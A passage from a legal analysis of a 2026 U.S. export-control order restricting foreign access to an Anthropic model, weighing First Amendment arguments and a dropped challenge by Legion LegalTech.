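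Those complaints apply quite well to the June order. Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had to show to get a licence, the rule he cited presumes refusal, and the courts can barely review the result. However, *Bernstein* is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules before those judges could decide.

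Bernstein also wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5's code secret and sells access to the model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model looks more like Bernstein, but the panel relied on people being able to read source code, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numerical weights.

There is little law on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

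The best argument for First Amendment protection is that Americans have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court applied in 1965 to communist propaganda mailed from abroad. A person who asks Fable 5 to explain a medical study is reading and learning much as they would from a book. The developer also makes choices about what the model outputs, somewhat as an editor does.

The main argument against treating a model's answers as speech is that no person chooses the words, and that some answers do things as well as inform. A working exploit breaks into a computer whether or not anyone reads it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech, but upheld a judge's ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, a court would probably uphold a narrow restriction on producing working exploits,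 even if it regarded a model's answers generally as speech.

A ban on the whole model is harder to defend. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government needed an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks easily meets the first requirement. On the second, a judge would ask why a flaw in the safeguards against hacking meant that a foreign student in Boston had to lose help with an essay. Officials could answer that no repair was ready and that they had no quick way to block only the dangerous requests. That might justify a short suspension, but the argument would become less convincing each week the suspension continued.

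The government also has a strong reply in the Supreme Court's 2020 holding that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, because the June order, as written, restricted only foreigners. But foreigners living in the United States do have those rights, and so does Anthropic. Americans also lost access, though the government would call that Anthropic's decision.

Congress and Commerce have already exempted published software and "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay traces these exemptions to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. But the exemptions cover only some cases, and officials are the first to decide whether they apply. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this puts protected expression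 at risk. A company that fears an unexplained order may make its model refuse lawful but awkward requests, and its users would not know why.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

One company, Legion LegalTech, sued to challenge the June order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. It makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it depends on Anthropic's models. The company is American, based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

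Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it expected to fall permanently behind its competitors. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction suspending the order during the case. Besides its argument about informational materials, Legion argued that letting someone use a model over the internet does not release the technology behind it. Legion was a sympathetic plaintiff because its Canadian staff had no apparent connection with any country's military intelligence.

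Legion might well still have lost. Decisions of the D.C. Circuit bind the court where it sued, so *Changji Esquel* would have applied. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had violated a clear prohibition in the statute, or rely on the Constitution. Its best chance was probably section 4817's express ban on controlling informational materials, but it would have had to persuade the judge that a model counts as such material.

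The judge never had to decide Legion's case, because Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the company sued and it had dropped the suit by the end of July. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was really about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

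Federal courts decide only live disputes, but if the government withdraws an order, a judge may still hear the case unless it is clear that the government will not do the same thing again. Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls, so Legion could argue that its case should continue. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for more litigation.

Anthropic took no part in the suit. When The Next Web asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". It was negotiating with the department that could restore its models, and a lawsuit might have slowed the talks.

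Courts can move fast enough to matter in a dispute like this. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the June order lasted 18 days. But courts take much longer to resolve a case fully. The appeal in *Changji Esquel* ended two years after Commerce listed the company, and it settled only whether the company could get a temporary injunction. Until another case gets that far, Commerce can go on treating access to a hosted model as an export.
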